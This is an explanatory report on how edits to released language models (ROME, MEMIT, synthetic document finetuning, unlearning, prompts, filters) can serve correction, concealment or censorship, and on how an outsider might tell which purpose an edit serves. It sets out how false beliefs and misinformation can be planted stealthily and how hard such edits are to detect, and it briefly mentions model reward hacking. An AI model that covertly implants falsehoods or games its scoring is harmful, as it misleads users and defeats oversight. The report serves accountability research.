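# Telling Correction, Concealment and Censorship Apart in Edits to Released AI Models

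## Edits to a released model and the three purposes they serve

A post-deployment edit is any change to an AI model's answers made after the model's release. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers edit them to fix mistakes and to withhold dangerous instructions. A government, or a company under government pressure, can use the same techniques to hide an unwelcome fact. A person who sees only the answers usually cannot tell which purpose an edit serves.

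### What a released model consists of, and why it keeps changing

A language model's core is a very large set of numbers called weights. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that researchers often use in experiments, has about 70 billion of them. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the next word well. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes the bare model as just an architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation) plus the trained numbers, with one basic function: generating "statistically likely continuations of word sequences". The model contains no list of facts that an editor could open and amend. Floridi (2023) similarly argues in *Machine Unlearning* that ChatGPT has learnt from data but does not hold the data, so there is no file to erase.

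Most users reach a model through a product, and the company that runs the product has added other components around the model. A system prompt, which users normally don't see, gives the model standing instructions before every conversation. Many products also use retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, so that an answer can draw on that day's news. An output filter, which is a separate program, can block or replace the model's answer before the user sees it. Changing any of these components can change the answers without changing the weights.

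Companies have many ordinary reasons to make such changes. A model's training data ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff, so it lacks information about later events. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, write that researchers developed knowledge editing to address this problem by changing one or a few facts in a model while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. Many providers also retrain their models periodically to keep them competitive and up to date, as Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*.

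Safety work adds more changes. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reports that developers now spread safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Monitoring is of little use unless developers act on the results, which will often mean editing the model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment's 2026 edition found that improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, the refinement of a model for specific tasks after its main training. Suspicious edits are therefore mixed in with a great many routine ones.

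### Correction, concealment and censorship

Suppose that one company runs one chat model and makes three edits to it in the same week. All three examples are invented.

A country's head of government lost an election after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model still gives the loser's name when asked who holds the office. The company changes the answer to the winner's name. This is a correction, an edit that replaces a false or outdated answer with one better supported by evidence available to outsiders. Here the evidence is the election result, which anyone can look up.

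A tester then discovers that the model will accurately explain a difficult step in making a pathogen. The company edits the model so that it no longer gives this explanation, which is dangerous because it is accurate. This is concealment, an edit that withholds true information because of the harm someone could do with it. The term implies no blame here.

The last edit concerns a massacre decades ago, when soldiers killed several hundred demonstrators in a provincial city. Survivors' testimony and hospital records support this account, but the government denies it. An official lets the company know that its licence to operate depends on how its model describes the event. The company then edits the model to replace its description of the killings with one of "disturbances" with an unknown number of casualties. This is censorship, an edit that suppresses or distorts a true or arguable claim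 because someone with power doesn't want it known or believed. The definition includes arguable claims because powerful people also suppress unsettled ones. If historians disagreed over whether 200 or 900 people died, deleting the higher estimate to please the government would still be censorship.

Whether an edit is a correction depends on the evidence for the old and new answers, which an outsider can examine. Concealment and censorship both take something true, or at least arguable, away from the user. They differ in the reason for the edit, which may be recorded only in a company's internal messages.

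Some removals don't fit neatly into correction, concealment or censorship. Floridi describes a "delete culture" in which people make lawful information unavailable, mostly to protect privacy or intellectual property, and he distinguishes it from censorship. The standard privacy case is the 2014 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that required Google to leave a Spanish man's financial history out of its search results. The information was true and its spread could hurt him, so concealment seems the right word. If he had been a serving finance minister, the same removal would start to look like censorship. An edit that stops a model from reproducing a copyrighted novel word for word falls outside all three definitions, because it doesn't remove a claim about the world.

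### Why the purposes are hard to tell apart from outside

Each of the three invented edits affects the user in the same way, by removing a statement from the model's answers. The new answer reads like the old one and has no date or mark of revision. Someone who first asks on Friday can't know that the answer was different on Monday, let alone why it changed. Even a user who asked on Monday has only weak evidence of an edit, because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries without being edited.

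We cannot sort edits into correction, concealment and censorship just by checking whether the new answer is true, false or a refusal. A censor may be content with a refusal, and concealment can work through falsehood. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) lists replacing dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods as one use of implanted beliefs. A model edited this way would give a confident but wrong account of the pathogen step, much as a censored model does of the massacre.

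Technical writing also tends not to distinguish the purposes. Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen data, or the ability to produce chosen information, without full retraining. Liu lists private data, stale knowledge, copyrighted material, dangerous capabilities and misinformation among the things people want to remove this way. When Liu sorts the motives into two groups, stale knowledge and dangerous knowledge both fall under "model correction & editing". This grouping is sensible for an engineer, since the work is similar, but poor for anyone who wants to know whether the public has lost access to a truth.

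Floridi warns that someone has to decide which information is undesirable, and that autocrats could make unlearning a powerful tool for censorship and propaganda. Youssef and colleagues collect experiments that illustrate a related risk. In one, researchers used the kind of editing methods built for updating facts to plant the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. The labels people give their own edits don't reliably show which purpose the edits serve. The government in the invented example would call its edit a correction of a foreign slander, or defend it as concealment of a story that might start a riot.

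A hosted model runs on the company's own servers and answers questions over the internet, so the company can replace one version with another for every user at once. Users keep nothing of the old version except the answers they saved. Older media leave more behind. A newspaper that gets a name wrong can print a notice stating the error, and copies of the original issue stay in libraries. A publisher who withdraws a book cannot take back the copies readers already own.

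Floridi distinguishes blocking information, which makes it hard to reach, from deleting it, which removes it entirely. The Google ruling only blocked the Spanish man's history, which a determined person could still find through a version of the search engine for another region. An output filter on a chatbot also blocks information, and the company can remove the filter as easily as it added it. Successful unlearning would delete the information, at least from that model.

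People who download a model's weights can at least keep the old copy and compare, but they face a different danger. Youssef and colleagues describe how a malicious editor could alter a downloadable model, advertise it as better at summarising news, and upload it again to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, which does not check whether the advertised training accounts for all the changes. They accept that most lay users rely on hosted products instead, and consider the companies behind those products unlikely victims unless an employee carries out the attack. This covers a rogue insider, but not an edit that the company's own management orders, as in the massacre example.

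Chatbots are widely known to make mistakes, and Youssef and colleagues argue that a user who notices something questionable will put it down to an "AI mistake" and look no further. This is a plausible inference, but the studies they cite show only that readers find model-written text credible, not whom readers blame when it is wrong. The damage can also spread beyond the chatbot's users. A journalist who writes with the help of an edited model can pass its false claim to readers who don't know that a model was involved.

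### What "belief" means when the believer is a model

An edit may change only the text a model displays, or it may change what the model relies on when it reasons. Researchers describe this difference in terms of the model's beliefs. Here, a model believes a claim if it has a stable disposition to answer and reason as if the claim were true, whether or not the model is conscious.

The definition comes from the dispositional account of belief, a long-standing position in philosophy. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets it out, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true, for instance by assenting when asked and relying on it when making plans. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, narrows this account for language models. A model has "belief*", with the asterisk setting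 aside any conscious aspect, if it would consistently output the claim when asked about it and would frequently do so when the claim bears on some other question. Sutradhar and Roger use a similar standard in their experiments, where a model believes a fact if "it behaves as if it does". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that lasting beliefs would be encoded in a network's weights and passing judgments in its activations, the numbers that arise while it processes a particular text.

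A standard objection to the dispositional account of belief is that people can believe something without showing it in their behaviour. The encyclopedia's example is a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. The same can be true of a model behind an output filter. The filter removes every mention of the massacre, but the weights may be unchanged, in which case the model would describe the killings as before if the filter were removed. So a missing answer is poor evidence that the model has lost the belief. The relevant dispositions include what the model produces when a question touches the claim only indirectly, such as a request for a timeline of the commanding general's career.

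In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this idea to measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. One of their false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. If a model fully believes this, the wrong temperature should appear in code it writes for a smart oven and affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The model should still hold the claim after arguing with a second model that points out contradictions. Its internal states for the claim should also resemble those for true statements.

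When the researchers only put a false claim in the system prompt, the model did well at applying it in the practical tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger found something similar in Qwen3-8B, a small model. When they gave the unmodified model a false fact in its prompt, it acted on the fact without citing the prompt in only 9 percent of its responses to simple questions. An instruction in the prompt can thus change a model's answers substantially without changing its beliefs much.

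Belief in this sense comes in degrees and can vary from task to task. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this false law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Not everyone is comfortable with the word "belief" here. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan held that the bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) allows that it is natural to speak loosely of the beliefs of a system built on such a model, but still urges caution about language that makes these systems sound human. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers "quasi-beliefs". This disagreement matters little for the study of edits, because a user who asks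 about the massacre and reads about "disturbances" has lost a true account whether or not the machine has any notion of truth.

Experiments can test a separate question, whether talk of belief helps predict a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the models 16 different questions about each case. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Weaker models scored much lower. The test covered yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty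 rather than stored facts such as the name of a head of government, so it provides only indirect evidence about edited facts. Still, the results suggest that talk of belief suits today's strongest models better than it suited their predecessors.

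## How a released model's answers are changed

A company can change a released model's answers by altering its weights. It can rewrite a single stored fact, train the model on invented documents, apply unlearning or train the model to refuse. It can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the system prompt, change the sources the model retrieves or filter the output. Some of these methods give the user a new claim, while others leave a gap or produce a refusal. They also differ greatly in cost and in how well the change holds up under questioning.

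### Rewriting a single fact in the weights

In a locate-and-edit method, an engineer finds the part of the network that supplies a fact and rewrites the numbers there. The best-known such method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), dates from 2022. Newer methods have overtaken it, but many build on its arithmetic, which is simple enough to work by hand.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first had to find where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its internal states. Then they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. With the noise still in place, they restored one internal state at a time to its recorded value to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again. Over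 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word or word-piece at a time.

The researchers then treated one matrix in such a block as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key, goes in. Multiplying it by the matrix gives a second list, the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To make the table return something else for one key, ROME changes the matrix as follows:

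W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one. The key for the chosen subject is k∗, which the researchers obtain by averaging the layer's activations over a set of short random texts that end with the subject's name. The new value, v∗, makes the model give the desired answer. The researchers find it with a search that penalises drift in the model's general representation of the subject. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

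The term v∗ − Wk∗ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the old matrix gives. Dividing by (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ scales the change so that the new matrix returns exactly v∗ for k∗. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change away from directions that other keys use often, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

Suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so W returns every input unchanged. Let k∗ = (1, 0) and v∗ = (0, 1). The old matrix gives Wk∗ = (1, 0), so the gap v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1), and the change to the matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited matrix now turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended, and still returns (0, 1) unchanged. But the edit also affects inputs that overlap with k∗. For example, (1, 1) used to give (1, 1) and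 now gives (0, 2). Real keys overlap too, so an edit to one fact can disturb others.

The arithmetic is the same whether v∗ encodes a true answer or a false one. With a key for the country's highest office, v∗ could encode the name of the election's winner or of someone who never stood. Meng and colleagues built a test set of deliberately false statements, CounterFact, because if a model could already give the right answer, giving it after an edit doesn't show that the edit worked. Researchers still use CounterFact in 2026, so they measure progress in correcting models partly by how well they can make models give false answers.

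On another test, which covered 10,000 facts, Meng and colleagues got the desired answer 99.8 percent of the time after editing, compared with 22.2 percent before. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to plant misinformation, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". On Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, ROME planted 90 percent of false claims about everyday matters, and 70 percent survived when the question was reworded. For false claims in specialist language, the figures were 52 and 47 percent.

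Such success rates overstate how well the method works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) retested single edits under conditions closer to ordinary use, and ROME's success on one set of questions fell from 95.5 to 58.5 percent. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that an edited model tended to answer "YY" whether researchers had taught it that "XX is YY" or that "XX is not YY". The edit seems to link a subject to a word largely regardless of what the sentence means. A censor who edited a model to say "the soldiers did not fire" might therefore make it more likely to say that they did.

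Edits also carry over poorly to related questions. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, used ROME to plant false facts in Llama 3 8B, then asked questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The model repeated the planted facts every time but reached the conclusion they implied in only 21 percent of cases, up from 16 percent before the edit. A user would therefore get the new claim by asking directly, but quite possibly the old claim or a confused answer by asking indirectly.

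Edits can also fail in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), edited reasoning models often returned to the outdated fact as they reasoned, even though the edit had made them predict the right next word. In *CRANE* (2026), a model that reads both text and images explicitly rejected an edited fact in its written reasoning because the picture contradicted it.

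Work from 2025 and 2026 has removed some older limits, including the restriction to short answers. ROME changes a short answer about a subject, such as a name or a city, but replacing an account of a massacre takes at least a paragraph. In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested editors on long free-form answers and scored the overlap with the desired text out of 100. An unedited Llama 3 8B scored 20, and ROME raised this only to 24. The DynEdit method reached 92, and 80 when the researchers reworded the question. It edits a long answer piece by piece and concentrates on the words the unedited model finds hardest to predict, which tend to be names, dates and other details that carry the content. These tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the far larger models behind popular products.

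The other limit was the number of edits. MEMIT, a successor of ROME, can write thousands of facts into a model in one batch, but new facts arrive a few at a time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied edits one after another, using both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that protects existing knowledge more strictly. With both methods, after 2,000 edits, the edits stopped taking hold and the model's general command of language collapsed. Making 10,000 edits in a single batch did not cause this damage.

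Their explanation is that small disturbances accumulate. The worst-case change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits with methods that ignore earlier edits, but only logarithmically with methods that account for them. Liu and colleagues derived an update rule that, after each new edit, gives the same matrix as a single batch of all the edits so far, apart from rounding errors. In principle, a company could use this rule every day for years without degrading the model, whether to correct errors or to suppress facts it had been told to censor.

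### Training on invented documents

Synthetic document finetuning takes more work. The editor writes a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true and has another model produce thousands of documents set in that world, such as news reports, textbook chapters and academic papers. The editor then trains the target model on them. The documents mention the claim as an accepted fact, the way real documents mention real facts, so they don't need to include arguments for it.

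Slocum and colleagues, whose idea of belief depth the previous section described, compared this method with system prompts and with AlphaEdit. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

- events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
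- conceivable but false events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The training data for each implanted fact consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents, each starting with a short tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions, which a suspicious user might notice.

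The researchers scored each method on three measures of belief depth: generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness under challenge, and how closely the model's internal representation of the claim resembles that of true statements. AlphaEdit did badly on all three, often planting one aspect of a claim without a coherent belief around it. System prompts did well on generality but failed on robustness. Document training often did well on all three, except with egregiously false claims. When the researchers told a model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, its belief in the implanted claim fell only slightly. In debates, the trained models often tried to convince their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

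Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in the false facts either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, on some of these facts and made it think for longer before answering, up to 1,200 tokens (words or word-pieces). In one transcript it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted 450°F. As described above, reasoning models edited by locate-and-edit methods tended instead to recover the old fact.

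The team trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. After either a system prompt or document training, a standard probe mostly labelled the implanted claims true and the facts they replaced false. This probe seems to be a lenient test, since the models given a system prompt passed it but stopped asserting the claims under pressure. A stricter probe, which the team trained on a smaller model with both true and false implants, picked out most of the false ones. It missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

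The deepest edits were therefore the plausible ones about recent events, which include both routine corrections and quiet lies about last year's news. The unedited model already tended towards several of the false claims about later events, which made them easier to implant. How easily an edit could overwrite knowledge of an old massacre probably depends on how much the model's training data covers it. Slocum and colleagues expected obscure knowledge to be easier to overwrite than entrenched knowledge. If so, a killing in a provincial city would be easier to overwrite than a famous battle. But Chen and colleagues found specialist falsehoods harder to plant than everyday ones, at least with ROME, so the pattern is not settled.

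Training on documents has limits. Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, but rewriting a whole period of history would take many claims that fit together. Changing a model's conduct also looks harder. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from going on to misbehave more widely, but they did not.

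The main burden is that each new set of claims needs its own documents and its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid repeating this work by training a single model to treat as true whatever fact appeared in a marked field of its prompt. They generated roughly ten thousand false facts, with a few hundred documents for each, and trained Qwen3-8B to follow each stated fact with a document that assumed it was true. They then tested the model with facts that were not in its training data. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

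The model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs instilled by a separate training run for each fact. The researchers also rewarded the model for not citing the field. This raised the measured belief further, but they warn that such training makes the measure harder to trust. The model was small, and they built the method for safety tests, where it can help if a model believes it is not being tested. Still, an operator with a model like this could change what it treats as true by editing one line of text, and the weights would contain no trace of that claim.

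### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the material whose influence the developer wants gone, and usually a retain set, which is everything else. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives a representative objective:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises L_forget(θ; D_f) + λ · L_retain(θ; D \ D_f)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and θ̂ for the weights after unlearning. D is the whole training set, D_f is the forget set, and D \ D_f is the rest of D. L_forget penalizes remaining knowledge of the forget set, L_retain penalizes poor performance on the rest, and λ sets how much L_retain counts. In the simplest versions, the developer reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step makes those texts less likely.

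The choice of λ can change which weights the procedure selects. Suppose one candidate set of weights has a forget penalty of 0.2 and a retain penalty of 1.0, because the edit removed the targeted knowledge thoroughly but damaged much else. Another has penalties of 0.6 and 0.3, because it keeps more of the targeted knowledge but is less damaged. With λ = 1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the procedure selects the second candidate. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.3 and 0.63, so it selects the first.

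This objective specifies what the model should stop producing but not what it should produce instead. A user who asks about the forgotten subject may get a vague reply, a wrong guess or nonsense. Unlearning would be a poor tool for the election example because it could remove the loser's name without supplying the winner's. It is better suited to removing the pathogen step and, unfortunately, the massacre. But overdoing it is risky for a censor, since forgetting something too thoroughly can reveal that it was in the training data, as Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) note in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous.

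Marino and colleagues also define success strictly, by comparing unlearning with retraining the model from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, retraining could produce many different models, each with some probability. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same models with the same probabilities. It is approximate if, for every possible outcome, neither method's probability exceeds the other's multiplied by e^ε, plus δ, where ε and δ are small numbers the developer chooses. This comparison takes too much computation for a modern language model, so researchers mostly test the unlearned model's answers instead.

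Good answers on such a test are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and argue that people who write about unlearning often confuse the two. In an extended version, the same team (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why doing either one does not accomplish the other.

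Suppression leaves the information in the weights, where it can still affect answers or appear in response to unusual prompts. Removal, meaning retraining without the data, doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce the information either, because a model generalises from the remaining data. If a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number, the retrained model may still produce that number because it has learnt what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, could still draw something like him because he appeared in the background of people's own photographs in its training data.

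In the massacre example, a company could delete every article that describes the killings, but the model might still infer the event from the hospital's annual figures and a sudden gap in the commanding general's career. Deleting those as well would damage the model's knowledge of medicine and military history in the region. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem using the example of "Spiderman", where a narrow deletion misses too much and a broad one also removes spiders, comics and the colours red and blue.

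Most current unlearning for chatbots suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning by how thoroughly it removes knowledge. At the lowest level, the model merely stops giving the answer to ordinary questions. At higher levels the knowledge inside the model is weaker but partly recoverable, and at the highest it is gone. The survey places most reversed-training methods at the lowest level and calls the highest an open challenge. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, also finds full and irreversible erasure hard to guarantee. A user may also bring the knowledge back by supplying part of it in the conversation, since the model can still reason from what it reads there. This makes dangerous information harder to conceal, but it is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about censorship, because a suppressed fact is often still in the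 model.

### Refusals, instructions, sources and filters

Refusal training also changes the weights. Developers train the model on many examples of refusals to a certain kind of request, and it learns to refuse such requests itself. Bogen and colleagues group this kind of extra training with output suppression and think it is closer to alignment, the training that shapes a model's general behavior, than to forgetting. The user sees an open refusal, which at least shows that there is something to ask about. The training can be fragile. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used ROME to write a single unethical response into a model, and the model then refused less often on other topics too.

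A system prompt changes only the text given to the model. The operator can state a new fact, forbid a subject or prescribe a phrase such as "disturbances", and the user may see any of the three outcomes. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs collapse under pressure. Careless wording does not explain this result, because they had another model write 20 system prompts for each false fact, as persuasive as possible, and used the most effective one.

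Mao and colleagues tested a related technique on models whose weights they could not change. It adds the new fact and some worked examples to the prompt. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, repeated the edited facts 93 percent of the time but drew the right conclusion from several of them only 29 percent of the time. A more elaborate method that splits the question into steps raised the second figure to 69 percent. Stronger models generally took up the planted facts more readily than weaker ones, so in this setting at least, better reasoning helped the false facts spread to other answers.

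A retrieval change alters what the model reads before it answers. In an experiment from *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), researchers made counterfactual versions of 356 test questions and updated the store of facts the model worked from. The model reasoned well from the new facts without retraining. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) proposes LightEdit, which keeps edits outside the model and selects the relevant ones when a question arrives.

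Storing edits outside the model works better, by the usual measures, than changing its weights. Mao and colleagues tested WISE, which keeps new facts in a side memory, on Llama 3 8B. Every edit succeeded, and the answers to unrelated questions did not change. The user sees a new claim, perhaps with a link that makes it look well supported. The weak point is the selection step, where the program must recognise that a question touches the edited fact. If it fails to, the model answers from its weights. The model might then mention the killings when asked for the general's biography, even though it no longer mentions them when asked directly about the city.

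Some output filters search for fixed phrases, while others are trained models that classify text as forbidden or allowed. When a filter blocks an answer, the user typically sees a refusal or a stock message. A developer can also filter questions, so that the model never receives the blocked ones. Filters let through some disguised descriptions of forbidden material and block some harmless sentences that resemble it.

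Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman, so the information remains in the system even if it has gone from the model. This matters for accountability because, by the same logic, a company that filters out mentions of a massacre must keep a list of phrases or a set of training examples that describes it.

### How cheap and how well hidden edits are

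Youssef and colleagues argue that knowledge editing suits malicious users because it is easy to obtain, effective, hard to notice and takes little computing power. Free software packages apply the main methods to many models and come with example code. Ordinary finetuning of a whole model takes thousands of examples and alters every weight, whereas ROME needs one example per fact and alters at most 1 percent of the weights. MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights. MEND, which trains a helper network to predict the necessary changes, takes less than 7 seconds once that network is trained. The edited model runs as fast as before.

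The paper calls an edit "stealthy" if it leaves the model's other knowledge and its general abilities unchanged. It also discusses the objection that edits often cause wider damage, which would soon expose a saboteur. Some single edits with ROME have wrecked a model, and long series of edits have made models forget earlier edits and then nearly everything else.

They reply that researchers have already fixed much of this. Small changes to ROME's code prevent the collapses after single edits, and most of the reported side effects come from locate-and-edit methods rather than the alternatives.

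The evidence since then supports both sides. The update rule from Liu and colleagues is the sort of repair that the reply predicts. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reports that after 100 edits with most methods, reasoning models scored close to zero on tests of mathematics and other subjects, though AlphaEdit held up much better. Such damage would stop someone who wanted to change a large number of facts, but it would hardly hinder a censor who wanted to hide one massacre.

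Edits can damage a model and still be hard to detect. Mao and colleagues found that ROME left the answers to supposedly unrelated questions unchanged in only 42 percent of cases on Llama 3 8B, yet the model's scores on general benchmarks barely moved. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, it scored 62.2 percent before the edits and 61.1 after. The damage may be mostly to answers about closely related facts, which general benchmarks rarely test. Chen and colleagues also found that such scores were little help in telling a maliciously edited model from one with ordinary corrections or no edits.

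Stealth in this sense protects an edit from users and routine testing, but not from someone who holds the weights. In the worked example, the two rows of the change, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), are multiples of each other, as are all the rows of a real ROME edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to find the edited layer.

The low price matters most to outsiders who tamper with a downloadable model on a small budget. A company that hosts a chatbot can afford any of these methods, and for many purposes the cheapest is a sentence in the system prompt. Its choice probably depends more on how deep the change must go and what traces it is willing to leave in its files. The table compares the methods on these points. "Trace" means what someone with full access to the system could find, since a user of a hosted model sees only the answers.

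| Method | Cost | Trace left | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate-and-edit (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | One example per fact; seconds to minutes on a small model | Altered numbers in one or a few layers | Easy with a saved copy of the old weights, hard without one |
| Synthetic document finetuning | Tens of thousands of generated documents and a training run for each set of claims | Changes spread across the network, and the documents if the company keeps them | Easy with a saved copy; argument alone rarely shifts a plausible claim |
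| Training to believe facts stated in the prompt | One large training run, then a line of text per fact | General training in the weights; the particular claim only in the prompt | Delete the line |
| Retraining without the chosen data | Highest of all | An entirely new set of weights | Requires the old model |
| Approximate unlearning | Extra training, far cheaper than full retraining | Altered weights, sometimes a conspicuous gap, and often the knowledge itself | Easy with a saved copy; partial recovery is often possible without one |
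| Refusal training | Example refusals and extra training | Altered weights and open refusals | Easy with a saved copy; later edits can weaken it by accident |
| System prompt | A few sentences | None in the weights; the text itself | Delete the sentences |
| Retrieval change | An altered entry or list of sources | None in the weights; the altered entry or list | Restore the entry or list |
| Output filter | A separate program to build and run | None in the weights; rules or examples that describe what it blocks | Switch it off |

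## Tests for telling correction, concealment and censorship apart

Suppose that two companies run copies of the same model, which tells users that inspectors have found a crack near the northern spillway of a large dam. Both companies remove this fact from the weights, using the same method and settings. The first company does so because the police have warned of a plot to blow up the dam, so its edit is concealment. The second does so because the minister who built the dam faces an election and has complained, so its edit is censorship. The two edited models are identical, so nobody could tell the edits apart by inspecting the weights.

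An assessor, such as a journalist, an auditor or a judge, therefore needs evidence from outside the model about whether the removed claim was true, what reasons the company had for removing it, and how the company treats similar facts. An edit that follows the law can still be censorship, because a government that denies a massacre can also outlaw the survivors' account of it. For this reason, it isn't enough to ask whether the content is illegal in itself, which is how Floridi separates delete culture from censorship.

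The philosopher Sissela Bok found secrecy too ambiguous for any single criterion. According to a 1982 Kirkus review of her book *Secrets*, she thought that secret practices protect some people's liberty and impair that of others. Classifying an edit also takes several tests. The seven below draw on philosophy, human rights law and research on political bias. The combination is this report's own, and nobody has yet tried it on a large set of real edits.

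### Was the old answer false?

To pass the truth test, an edit must replace a false or outdated answer with one that is better supported by evidence outsiders can check. The election example passes easily. An assessor must check both answers because an edit can replace one error with a worse one. If a model's answer was that 900 demonstrators died when hospital records support about 400, that answer was wrong, but changing it to "a few injuries" would not correct it.

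The evidence has to be open to outsiders because sincerity is not enough. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the example of a creationist who wants schools to stop teaching evolution. He believes evolution is false and wants to replace it with what he considers a more accurate account, so he isn't trying to hide a truth. A ministry or company could be sincerely mistaken in the same way.

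The test works badly where the people who want the edit also control the evidence. In the massacre example, the official casualty figures may be the easiest records to find, because the government published them and locked away the hospital's files. An assessor who counted only what is easy to check would approve the false figures. It helps to ask who produced each record and whether anyone was free to contradict it. The test also depends on the evidence available at the time of the edit, so a company that updates a model's medical advice to match the best available studies has made a correction, even if later studies overturn their findings.

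### What could a reader do with the information?

If the old answer was true or arguable, the assessor next considers the harm the company says it fears. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His list includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and embarrassment hazards, where someone suffers distress or a damaged reputation because embarrassing facts come out.

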